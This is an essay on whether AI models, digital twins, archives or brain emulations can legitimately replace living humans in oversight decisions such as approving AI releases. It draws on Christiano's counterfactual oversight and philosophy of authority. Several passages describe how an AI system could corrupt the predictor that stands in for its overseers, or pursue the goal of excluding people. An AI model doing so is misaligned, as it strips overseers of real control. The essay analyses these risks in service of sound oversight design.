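# Whether Simulated or AI-Predicted Stand-ins Can Legitimately Replace Living Humans in Oversight Decisions

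## What it means for something to stand in for a human overseer

Institutions reserve some decisions for people. For example, a company's directors vote on whether a product may ship, and a technician at a power plant can shut down a turbine that the automatic system would have kept running. An *oversight decision* is a decision to approve, veto, stop or correct what a system or institution does. A *living overseer* is a person who makes such a decision at the time and can answer questions about it.

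A *stand-in* is anything whose output people treat as the overseer's decision although the overseer did not make it. It could be a computer model trained on the overseer's past behaviour or a binder of old rulings. A stand-in may produce the right answer, but people dispute whether that answer carries the overseer's authority.

AI companies provide current examples of oversight decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. OpenAI also has a standing Safety and Security Committee for such questions. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. A few months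 later Altman left the committee and, as Fortune (2024) reported, it gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI says the committee exercises that power with the full board. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

As a simplified example, suppose a board of five people must approve each release of a powerful AI system. The members read the test results, question the engineers, argue, and decide by majority vote.

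### Authority and legitimacy

The OpenAI committee could give good advice from its first day, but it only later gained *decision authority*, the standing to settle a matter for others, which is distinct from skill at judging the matter. Philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgements give others a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give others a reason to act. A doctor's diagnosis is the standard example of theoretical authority. Most theorists add that the directives of a legitimate practical authority give "content-independent" reasons, which depend on who issued the directive and in what form, not on what it requires.

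So engineers who think the board was wrong to refuse a release still have a reason to hold it back. An outside expert with a better record than the board may change their minds about whether the system is safe, but her opinion gives them no such reason and does not block the launch. The board's authority also has limits. In the encyclopedia's example, a workplace manager's instructions can override an employee's view that some other activity would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the work is dangerous or immoral.

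*Legitimacy* is the property that gives those subject to a decision reason to accept it as binding, even when they disagree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this normative sense with the descriptive sense that the sociologist Max Weber made famous, in which a regime is legitimate when its people believe it is. A survey in which most employees said they trusted a simulated board would establish its legitimacy in Weber's sense, but not whether they had reason to accept its decisions as binding.

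Philosophers disagree about what makes an authority legitimate in the normative sense. John Locke looked to the consent of the governed. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgement. Both wrote about authority in general or about states, so their accounts need some adjustment to fit a company's release board. But neither account explicitly requires the authority to be a living person, so the definition of legitimacy alone does not rule out stand-ins.

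### Oversight and operational control

People use "human oversight" to cover two activities that matter differently to this question. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some systems, and developers often promise a "human in the loop", but according to *Humanwashing* (2026), hardly anyone examines what the oversight consists of. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight and call the pair "supervision". *Control* is operational and happens before or during a system's use, through measures such as sandboxes, programmed limits and shutdown procedures. *Oversight* happens at the level of governance, after the fact, or both, and includes audits, management reviews and accident inquiries. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often works by detecting them, repairing them or giving people an incentive to avoid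 the next one. Oversight can also prevent failures, but it needs control to do so.

Under this scheme, the five-member board's vote is oversight because it is an act of governance, even though it comes before the release. The software lock that keeps an unapproved model off the company's servers is control. An operator who presses an emergency stop is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood would call this human control, but the operator has also made an oversight decision, because she has stopped the system.

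Engineers often automate control without replacing a human overseer. A fuel injection system runs too fast for any person to supervise, so its designers set the permitted limits beforehand and the device enforces them. The overseer is replaced when something other than a person starts choosing the limits.

Where a stand-in takes over from a human overseer depends partly on who documents the system. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which a manager could document either as an automated process with a separate overseer or as a single system that includes the human. A company could likewise list a simulated board as one more automated check in its release process, but no board member would have considered the release.

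The practical pressure to find stand-ins comes mostly from the volume and speed of decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions a human can take: in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, watching and stepping in when something unusual happens; and over the loop, setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. It calls approval of every action "impossible by construction" for an AI agent that plans and acts throughout a long task. This is a strong reason to move people out of the loop for individual actions, but a much weaker reason to remove them from a board that meets once per release.

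### Four ways to replace the board

**A model of the five members.** A *modelled stand-in* is a system trained on data about a person or group to produce the decisions they would make. Engineers could train a model on each member's votes, questions and writings, then let the five models vote. A *digital twin* is a model of one particular person, used to predict that person's behaviour or to act in their name. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists twins that represent a professional's judgement as a direction for research.

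What a modelled stand-in is meant to preserve is the decision itself. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, make this exact. They write π\* for the way the real participants behave in each situation, and π̃ for the behaviour once models have taken some or all of their places. A mechanism τ, such as a voting rule, turns behaviour into an outcome ω. One could demand that the models say exactly what the people would have said. Jarrett and colleagues think this demands too much, because many differences in wording never affect the outcome, and also too little, because small errors can compound over several rounds of discussion. They measure the gap between outcomes instead:

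$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}[Q(\omega)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}[Q(\omega)]\Big)$$

Here *f* gives the distribution of outcomes that a mechanism produces, *Q* scores an outcome for each participant, and 𝓛 is the size of the discrepancy. A smaller result means a better representative. Because the formula takes the maximum, the models are judged by the least favourable mechanism and scoring in the chosen class.

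Suppose the living board would approve a release by five votes to zero, and the simulated board approves it by three to two. Under majority rule both boards approve the release, so if the score depends only on the outcome, the gap between them is zero. Adding a unanimity rule to the class of mechanisms creates a gap, because under that rule the living board still approves and the simulated one refuses. How well the simulated board represents the living one therefore depends on which features of the board's behaviour someone has chosen to count. Two dissents, or a difficult question for the engineers, don't affect the score if the mechanism doesn't use them. Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on groups of three to five people in Britain who wrote opinions on political questions and then criticised a draft consensus statement. They propose using the models for scenario studies and for designing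 better mechanisms, which is well short of giving the models the final say.

Political theorists have long distinguished resembling someone from having a mandate to act for them. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* separates portraying someone, as a picture does, from acting for someone, as a delegate does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, following Hanna Pitkin's classic study, lists separate standards for the two. We can judge representatives by how closely they resemble the people they represent, or by how they came to hold the position and whether those people can hold them to account. If a modelled stand-in does well, it does so by the standard of resemblance, and its accuracy alone doesn't show how it came to hold the position.

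An *archived stand-in* is a record of past decisions or instructions applied to a case their author did not consider. For example, a board might have ruled on a dozen AI system releases, with written reasons each time, and a clerk or a program now matches each new release to the closest precedent. Unlike a model of the board, the archive contains decisions the members really made, but they have not considered the present case. If they once approved a system that could only answer questions, that ruling does not settle what to do about a successor that can also send emails and spend money. Somebody has to decide which old case the new one resembles, and that choice may largely determine the outcome.

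The difficulty is smaller when the board has written its policy down in enough detail. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) used 300 synthetic projects to study the review "gates" that companies place before buying or releasing software. An ordinary rule-following program, given the policies and the facts in structured form, passed all 1,700 gates. The best of three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed about 95% of individual gates but completed only 77% of full sequences without a failure. So software can carry out a policy that already covers the case, at least on synthetic files, but this does not show that it can extend a board's rulings to cases they do not cover.

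**Approval inferred from general statements.** *Inferred approval* is approval that someone attributes to people from evidence about their wishes, without asking them. The board members may have said in speeches and minutes that they favour releases that help medical research and pose no serious risk of cyberattack. The new system appears to meet both conditions, so the company concludes that the board would approve. This inference tries to preserve the members' values, but it leaves out their judgement about whether the system meets the conditions, and their act of approving. The result is *hypothetical consent*, the consent a person would have given if asked. Ordinary consent changes what others may do; in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it gives someone permission to use a thing they had no permission to use before. Evidence about the members' wishes can suggest whether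 they would consent, but people disagree about whether it can replace their actual consent.

The evidence may not be about the right people. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic that lacks data on a patient named Diego and relies instead on data about "patients like Diego". A company could similarly rely on data about directors like these five.

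In *delegation to AI judgement*, an AI reads the test results and makes its own decision, without claiming to reproduce any person's. The board's function survives because the AI still examines each release and can refuse it. The five members' views no longer affect the decision unless the AI chooses to consult them.

What counts as a mistake depends on whether a stand-in is meant to predict the board's decision or make its own. If the living board would have approved a dangerous release, a model of the board that predicts a refusal has failed, because its task was to reproduce the board's decision. An AI asked to make its own assessment has succeeded if it refuses the same release for good reasons. A claim that a stand-in is "accurate" should therefore specify whether it is accurate about the board or about the release.

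### Advising, deciding by default, deciding outright

Any of these stand-ins could serve in three ways. It could *advise* the living board, for instance by predicting the members' objections before they meet. It could decide *unless the board objects*, with its decision taking effect after three days without an objection. Or it could decide *in the board's place*, with the members learning of the release from a log, if at all. Canale's distinction between a system's proposal and the mechanism that makes a commitment effective helps tell these roles apart. If the release cannot happen until the members vote, the stand-in is an adviser, however persuasive it is. According to Canale, a system that replaces a human reviewer also needs authority, meaning a mandate that permits it to act, in addition to having enough information and producing valid reviews.

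A stand-in that only advises the board does not replace it, because the board still decides. However, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can reshape a person's judgement while formal authority stays with that person, and board members who read a forecast of their own votes may drift towards it. That would be a defect in how the board exercises its authority, but the board would still hold that authority.

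A rule that a decision stands unless the board objects is harder to classify, because silence sometimes does amount to consent. In a standard example of tacit consent, the chair of a board meeting proposes a date for the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, it is clear how and when to object, objecting is easy, and the consequences of dissent are not too severe. A release notice that reached board members on Friday night with 900 pages of test results and took effect on Sunday would fail at least the requirement that objecting be easy.

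Lea Brilmayer changed the example so that a window washer swings in and makes the chair's proposal, and nobody says a word. The board has agreed to nothing, she contends, because a window washer has no standing to put proposals to it. The encyclopedia's reply is that consent, even tacit consent, might create an authority where none yet exists. That reply hardly helps the case for a stand-in, because the release board already exists and has its own rules about who may propose what. Before the board's silence can bind it, somebody entitled to do so must have authorized the stand-in to make proposals. Even then, whenever no member opens the file, only the stand-in has reached a verdict on the release. Deciding by default is therefore a form of replacement, as deciding outright is.

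### Four views of replacement

There are four competing views on those two uses. The first is that if a model reliably predicts the answer the board would have given, its answer can count as the board's. The second is that the better judgement should decide, whoever or whatever produces it, and that matching what five particular people would decide has no special value. The third is that only living people can hold the authority, no matter how accurate or wise a stand-in is. The fourth is that living people can appoint a stand-in, including a digital twin that acts in their name, as long as they can also revoke the appointment.

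## Why the question is not whether machines can be moral or be persons

Two other debates about machines are easily confused with the disagreement between these four views. *Machine ethics* asks whether an artificial agent can judge or act rightly. The *personhood* debate asks whether such an agent has rights or moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. The question about stand-ins is who is entitled to decide. For the release board, the three questions would be whether a machine can tell that a release is dangerous, whether switching the machine off would wrong it, and whether its refusal binds the company.

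*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models played the delegates to a constitutional convention for an imaginary community of AI agents. Forty sessions produced 627 clauses, and every session treated "digital slavery" as a red line. Most of the clauses recombined ideas from human constitutions with vocabulary about AI, and the paper concludes that the models can assist human lawmakers but still depend on human legal reasoning. This finding is about drafting skill, which is separate from the authority to make law. Even excellent drafts would have bound nobody, because a draft becomes law only when a body with the power to enact it does so.

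The essay *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the objectives its makers intend, from legitimacy, which concerns what gives anyone the right to set and enforce those objectives. It uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, meaning that people believe an authority is rightful, but the distinction also holds for the normative sense.

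### Where the answers come apart

Suppose the company replaces its board with a machine of perfect moral judgement. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes a similar machine, a digital mind that starts life with extensive moral knowledge and always wants to do what is right. The engineers would have an excellent reason to believe its verdicts, but that would not settle whether they had to obey them.

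The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that if being right were enough, we would have to settle whether Catholics are correct before we knew whether they had a right to rule. He thinks expertise can justify authority only when a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. The economist Bryan Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". Caplan may be right that the better judge should decide, but he has to defend that as a principle about authority, because showing that a machine judges well does not establish it.

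In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) separates three standards for the use of power: what someone uses it for, how they use it, and who they are. He illustrates the third with COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. Apple and Google chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing by health workers. Lazar objects that this choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, even if the companies chose better than the authorities would have.

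Moral status doesn't entitle anyone to a seat on the board either. The receptionist at the company is a person with full rights, but she has no vote on releases. An artificial person could be in the same position. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI could be a person without being sentient if it had the two "moral powers" that the philosopher John Rawls attributed to citizens. These are roughly a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of the good life. The paper holds that such a system would share our moral status, but that simply extending human rights and responsibilities to artificial persons would be untenable. It does not attribute the two powers to current AI systems.

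A director who skims the test results and asks weak questions still has a vote that counts as much as the best-prepared member's. Her colleagues can outvote her, and whoever appointed her can remove her, but until that happens a cleverer outsider cannot cast her vote for her. A director who took a bribe may well have forfeited her claim to anyone's compliance, but mediocre work is not nearly enough to forfeit it.

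A system can also hold power without good judgement, moral status or any right to decide. According to Lazar, something probably has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He adds that this requires neither moral agency nor sentience. A program that releases software on its own initiative, beyond its operators' control, could therefore exercise the board's power.

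### A board member as an emulation

One imagined case raises all three questions. A *whole-brain emulation* is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. Human emulations do not exist, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds in general "largely hypothetical". But suppose that Ana, one of the five board members, has her brain scanned, her body dies in the process, and a program with her memories logs on the next morning to vote.

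If the program is Ana, nothing has replaced her. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively holds that emulation can amount to survival, much as a person survives a coma. A director who recovers from a coma during her term still has her seat, and so would Ana, unless under the board's rules a member loses her seat when her body dies. The board could have such a rule, but on this view it would be removing a sitting member because of what her mind runs on, and she could reasonably ask the board to justify that.

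Ana's independence would be harder to protect than her identity. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, mentions the worry that an emulated mind would run on an operating system controlled by someone who doesn't have its interests at heart. If the company whose products Ana reviews also owns her server, it could restore yesterday's backup after each refusal and present the case again until she approved. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies would let people experiment to find a mind's psychological weak points. The company could test pitches on a spare copy and bring only the successful one to the meeting. Ana would have cast the vote herself, but it would be about as independent as a drugged director's vote.

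**If the program is a new person,** it has moral status, including a claim not to be deleted, but it does not hold Ana's seat on the board and so has no vote. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues that even a conscious emulation need not be the person whose brain it copies. According to the biostasis survey, some supporters of emulation go further and hold that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination would be a death. This person would remember Ana's years on the board and might share all her convictions, but that would not make it a director, just as an identical twin who shared her convictions would not inherit her directorship. Whoever fills vacancies could appoint the emulation, and its resemblance to Ana might be a very good reason to do so.

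If the program is only a model, it is an unusually accurate stand-in. Bonagiri and colleagues take this view of the digital twins they discuss, calling each "a representation of a person, not the person". The dispute is then the familiar one about whether a sufficiently accurate prediction can count as the board member's decision. Consciousness does not neatly separate this case from the others. *Replication Ethics* notes that a working emulation need not be conscious unless one holds the functionalist view that the right organisation is enough for a mind. But if *Artificial Persons* is correct, even an unconscious emulation could be a person.

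The board cannot learn which case it faces by asking the program. One respondent to the biostasis survey said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm. Likewise, if Ana would have insisted that she had survived, her emulation will insist on it too, whether or not she did. A perfect match with her voting record would not help either, because all three readings predict it.

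The case gets harder if the scan leaves the original Ana alive. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) raises the question of what rights the emulation and the living original would each have. The two can disagree in the same meeting, so they are not identical to each other and cannot both be Ana in the strict sense. *Replication Ethics* describes a more relaxed view, on which a future self is the same person only because, and only to the extent that, its thoughts are closely correlated with one's present thoughts. On that view identity comes in degrees, and presumably fades as the two accumulate different experiences. The board would still need a rule about who holds the seat, perhaps that the biological member keeps it. It could adopt one without settling the metaphysics, just as it sets the length of a term.

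### A thousand Anas

An emulation is easy to copy once it exists. If Ana made a thousand copies and each had a vote, they would outvote the other four members. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant creates many identities to gain influence. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) would block such attacks by admitting only "real, natural persons", each with one vote. That rule is a sensible defence against fake accounts and bots, but it is less clearly fair to emulations, which might be real people with no false identity.

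Making a thousand copies of Ana would not produce a thousand votes on an appointed board. If all the copies are Ana, they share the one seat she already had, and if they are new people, nobody has appointed them. Copying is a bigger problem in a democracy, where being a person and a member of the community is normally enough for a vote, so whoever can afford the most copies could win the election. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to prevent this, for example by making the creator share their voting power with the copies. Their later *Propositions* states that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

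Copies that share one vote still need a rule for when they disagree. Suppose a release needs four of the board's five votes, the other four members vote three to one in favour, and Ana's 1,000 copies split 600 to 400 in favour. If each copy casts a thousandth of a vote, the release gets 3.6 votes and fails. If the copies decide by majority how to cast Ana's whole vote, the release gets four votes and passes.

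*Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, considers other rules. One contributor proposed that copies should get votes only after they have had time to diverge from the original, as children wait eighteen years. Another replied that designers could make emulations that never diverge, and that evolutionary pressure would favour them. An emulation running ten times faster than a human would also experience a four-year government as forty years, which might seem to entitle it to more say. But another contributor noted that if money buys speed, weighting votes by speed would give the rich more power.

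One contributor suggested building a representative from every citizen's memories and merging duplicates, so that a person gains nothing by copying themselves. This is fanciful as a constitution, but an oversight board also has reason to discount duplicates. A thousand copies who have all read the same file are likely to miss the same flaw, so their unanimous approval is much weaker evidence that a release is safe than agreement among a thousand people who reached their conclusions separately.

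How much the copies matter morally is a separate question from how many votes they should get. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, which would make the suffering of a thousand copies a very large harm. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), suggests that deleting an emulation is at worst like property damage if other copies exist to restore it from. These views are hard to reconcile, but someone could accept either and still give the thousand copies a single vote.

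### Whether excluding emulations needs a justification

So far the emulations have been possible replacements for board members, but they might also be subject to the board's decisions. For example, the board might be reviewing an update to the software they run on, and a fault in it could erase them. Pointing out that moral status does not confer authority would then not be enough to exclude them, because people who must live under a decision often have a claim to some say in it.

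*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) develops this objection through Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an adult human's. Emma lives under legal, political and economic rules, but she can't vote, own property or make binding contracts. Her developer doesn't let her form political views because it wants a product that offends no users. We would call this disenfranchisement if it happened to a human. *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* (Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg, 2022) says that democratic theory conventionally bases inclusion on whether an entity is affected by a political unit's decisions, or subject to them, in the relevant way, neither of which requires the entity to be biological.

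Appealing to biology alone would be a poor answer. Aaronson considers the charge that treating emulations worse than brains is a "meatist" double standard. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They allow that communities may favour their own members, as states favour citizens over foreigners, but they warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. An emulation such as Ana, who has worked there for years, may also already be a member of the community.

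There are better grounds for limiting political power than biology. Bostrom and Shulman say that equal moral status need not mean equal treatment in every respect, and that a society might restrict the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. A company that could manufacture voters who favour its releases would in effect be voting for itself. This justifies controlling manufacture or making copies share a vote, but not silencing a single emulation that nobody made to gain votes. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's whole approach is too timid, because it tries to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the Declaration's basic categories will no longer apply.

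The objection succeeds against anyone who would exclude emulated persons without giving a reason. It supports a claim to be heard or to share in choosing the overseers, and human users whom a release puts at risk can make the same claim against a board of five living directors. But it does not entitle an emulation to Ana's seat, and it does not help a stand-in that is only a model of Ana, because such a model has no interests for the board to ignore.

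## The view that an accurate prediction of the overseer is enough

One view is that if a model of the five board members always gives the answer they would have given, its answer can count as the board's. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a detailed case for something close to this in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on Arbital from his blog on controlling AI systems. He started from the problem that a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment can make too many decisions too quickly for people to review.

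Christiano proposes a "human in the counterfactual loop" as another option besides full autonomy and a human in or on the loop. The system does what it predicts a human would have told it to do if it had asked.

### How the counterfactual loop works

A board that votes once per release has little need for such a scheme. But suppose the company also runs an AI agent that installs software patches on customers' servers, 200,000 times a day, and that the board is responsible for these decisions too. Christiano's procedure would go like this:

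1. The agent needs a human decision, such as whether to install a particular patch, and draws a random number.
2. With a very small probability, 0.001% in Christiano's example, the draw triggers a real consultation. The board receives the relevant context and gives its answer, possibly long after the agent has acted.
3. Whatever the draw, the agent predicts what the board would eventually say if the draw triggered a consultation.
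4. The agent uses that prediction in its decision as if the board had really said it.

A probability of 0.001% is one in 100,000, so the board would hear about two patches a day on average.

The last step applies even when the board really is consulted. Suppose the agent predicts approval and installs a patch on Monday, but the board, after studying the file, rejects the patch on Thursday. The board's answer will improve later predictions, and its members can order the patch's removal, but the patch has already been running for three days. The real consultations therefore work more like an audit than a veto, and when an action can't be undone, the board's answer may come too late to matter.

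### Why the system still has to ask sometimes

If the agent never consulted anyone, nothing would ever show whether its predictions were right. The random draw replaces a vague question about what the board would think with an ordinary conditional forecast of what its members will say if they are consulted. Someone can similarly predict whether a match will go ahead if it rains without knowing whether it will rain. Christiano argues that any useful predictor must be able to make such forecasts, and that the only extra requirement is that it can't foresee the draw.

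Christiano allows that a predictor that could handle more remote counterfactuals might not need a real overseer. Its designers could have it predict what Bob would say if they had trained him to oversee the system, without ever training him. Christiano assumes real consultations to be conservative.

Consultations also supply training data. A sophisticated system might need few of them, because it can learn from other evidence. In Christiano's example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can expect objections to any plan that involves dropping the boxes, without having seen anyone object to a dropped box. A weaker system may have to ask regularly, but many similar systems could share the answers, which would reduce the human effort needed per system. Overseers also need practice, since a person who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. Christiano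 thinks this is easy to avoid, because one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a few a month.

The randomness matters for another reason, which Christiano explains in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually train a system on examples that people have labelled and then release it into a world that may differ from those examples. Under counterfactual oversight, any case the system meets can become a training example, and the draw that determines this comes only after the system has made its decision. In symbols, let ℓ be the size of the system's prediction error in a given case, and let C be 1 if the draw triggers a consultation and 0 if it doesn't. Because the draw is independent of both the case and the prediction,

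$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid C=1] = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid C=0]$$

The average error is therefore expected to be the same in the cases the board reviews and the cases it never sees. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well in the reviewed cases must also behave well in the others. That holds for averages over many draws, but a board that reviews only a few cases could easily miss a rare and terrible mistake. The number of cases it would need to review can be calculated as in an audit.

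Christiano thinks most developers don't need the full scheme, which he calls overkill for ordinary purposes. He presents it as close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, except that the learning continues after release. He values it as a check on extreme cases. If a method that needs relatively few resources would keep working for very powerful systems, people can expect to find some workable method, whether or not it is this one.

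Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the same scheme and adds the condition that the prediction must not influence whoever produces the real answer. If the chair opens a meeting by announcing that the model predicts approval, the members may approve partly for that reason, and the model will look more accurate than it is. Dai calls this a self-confirming prediction. One commenter on his post worried that hiding a single prediction might not be enough, because if several groups predict the same thing, each group's model may be trained on outcomes that the others' visible predictions have influenced.

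The scheme fits the patches much better than the releases. At a rate of 0.001%, a board that reviews ten releases a year would expect to be actually consulted once every 10,000 years. The company could consult the board on every second release, but that would save very little of the members' time. Or the company could train the model on other evidence about the members, which would require the more sophisticated kind of predictor that Christiano describes.

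### What the prediction is meant to gain

Predicting the board's verdict saves time and money, because the agent can act in seconds and a few people can answer for any number of agents working in parallel. Christiano also claims that predicted oversight could be better than real oversight. Since the agent doesn't wait for the board's answer, the members can take as long as they like over the cases they do see. They can interview the engineers, argue, and come back the next day. The agent learns to predict the verdict they would reach after all that, and it can apply this standard to every patch, whereas members who had to approve 200,000 patches a day themselves would have almost no time for each one.

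The overseer could also be a larger group. Because a counterfactual loop leaves so much time for an answer, Christiano even imagines a "democracy-in-the-loop", though with some practical difficulties.

Unlike a written rule, a predicted overseer can object to things nobody thought of in advance. Christiano considers a trading system that buys whatever it expects to rise in price by the next day. Some of those purchases could be unethical or cause legal or political trouble, and some of the assets could turn out to be frozen. Nobody can list every such exception, but a good predictor of the overseer would identify most of them. Unlike an archive of old rulings on its own, the predictor can also adjust its answers to new circumstances, as long as it has information about what has changed and can predict how the overseer would respond.

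He also claims that a strong predictor makes failures easier to explain, because any failure comes either from the predictor or from a mistake that the human overseer would have made too. Suppose a patch crashes a hospital's servers. If the board would have rejected the patch, the engineers have to improve the predictor. If the board would have approved it, real oversight would not have prevented the crash either. In practice it may be hard to tell which happened, because the board members now know the outcome and may sincerely believe they would have refused. To find out, the company would need answers they gave to similar cases before the crash.

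Christiano makes a smaller claim about weaker predictors: such a system can make errors of judgement that a human would have caught, but its failures won't come from having different goals from the human. It may even decide better than a real person who is rushed or under emotional pressure. As a test, he proposes recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and seeing whether the AI or a person deciding at the time better predicts their conclusion. If the AI does, he thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes "substantially weaker".

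*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to collect data for something close to this test. The researchers gathered about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people, who estimated quantities or rated the truth of politicians' statements. In the estimation task, participants answered after 15 seconds and could then revise their answers after another minute, and again after three more. The aim was to predict people's slow judgements with the help of their fast ones. The researchers reported that the dataset had serious limitations. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than expected, and the researchers could hardly distinguish real differences between people from noise. The project therefore left Christiano's idea largely untested, and four minutes of thought is also a limited substitute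 for a board's deliberation.

### What Christiano concedes

Christiano says that a human in the counterfactual loop removes "some but not all of the concerns with automation". The system avoids whatever it predicts the human would object to, but its prediction can be wrong. The scheme also depends on the system's cooperation. An autonomous system whose goal was to exclude people would have many opportunities to do so, and the predictor is one more component it could corrupt. Christiano considers this added risk minor, because oversight by a real person already depends on a communication channel, the person's understanding of the situation, and software that responds to their answer.

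Dai is less reassured, pointing out that an imperfect model of a person might behave like a human-like agent with non-human values, which is worse than a model that is merely inaccurate. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than accurate prediction, or a hostile party might gain control of the answers the system learns from. If the agent expected a criminal group to blackmail three of the five members next month, its best prediction of the board's answers might be whatever the blackmailers wanted, and the accuracy of that prediction would not protect against the corruption.

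Christiano's most striking example is warfare, although he says it isn't his main concern. He thinks the scheme would be a "legitimate response" to the usual human rights concerns about autonomous weapons if the system passed his test of predicting considered human judgement better than a person on the spot. He suggests this may already be possible in simple contexts. He seems to use "legitimate" to mean that the response would adequately answer those concerns, which is a weaker claim than that a predicted order to fire has the authority of a real one. He also fears that arguments about human rights distract from a more serious danger, that such weapons could radically reduce the expense and risk of killing people. Better prediction would not reduce that danger, because there could be far more attacks even if each one met the standard of a careful officer with hours to think.

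### Whether a predicted committee needs to meet

Christiano keeps a few real consultations. A commenter named Charlie went further in a discussion with researchers who want people to stay involved. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that humans and AI should oversee AI systems together because each catches errors that the other misses. It also argues that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than anything else about human preferences, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

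Charlie objected to both claims under an earlier blog post on the same research by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. On the first, he argued that people's answers don't give direct access to an underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and someone has to interpret their answers before they can guide a decision. He added that people even disagree with themselves, which would be a paradox if humans were always accurate. Someone may answer a question and then, when asked about that answer, reject it, perhaps in favour of a non-human process.

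On the second, he expected AI to become good enough to predict human behaviour in new contexts. He thought this would nearly solve the problem if someone could find a philosophically satisfying way to reduce moral questions to questions about how people would behave in new situations. But it was bad news for anyone hoping to keep an AI *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it, by relying on its ignorance of what they would do.

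Bridgers, replying for the group, narrowed the claim about accuracy. She agreed that people can be wrong about their own values and what those values imply, especially when they are short of time or lack expertise. But she said that, by definition, a human value must be one that some humans actually hold. If no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action isn't in line with human values. She conceded that "accuracy" was misleading and that it would have been better to call humans the source of information about human values.

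Bridgers's example was a constitution, a set of written principles for an AI to follow. Carefully chosen people would deliberate about a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how the draft would apply in different scenarios. The people would then criticise it. Their disagreements might reveal an exception they had forgotten to mention or a trade-off the AI had missed. The AI could object when a criticism contradicted something they had said earlier. Bridgers contrasted this process with an AI writing its own constitution without asking the people whose values it is supposed to represent.

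Charlie accepted that humans are the source of information about their values, but he thought trying to make people more accurate was "doomed" as a main plan. People aren't very consistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can shift with the books they happen to read or how someone frames an argument. Some people may also regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human rather than noise to remove. He wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to this inconsistency.

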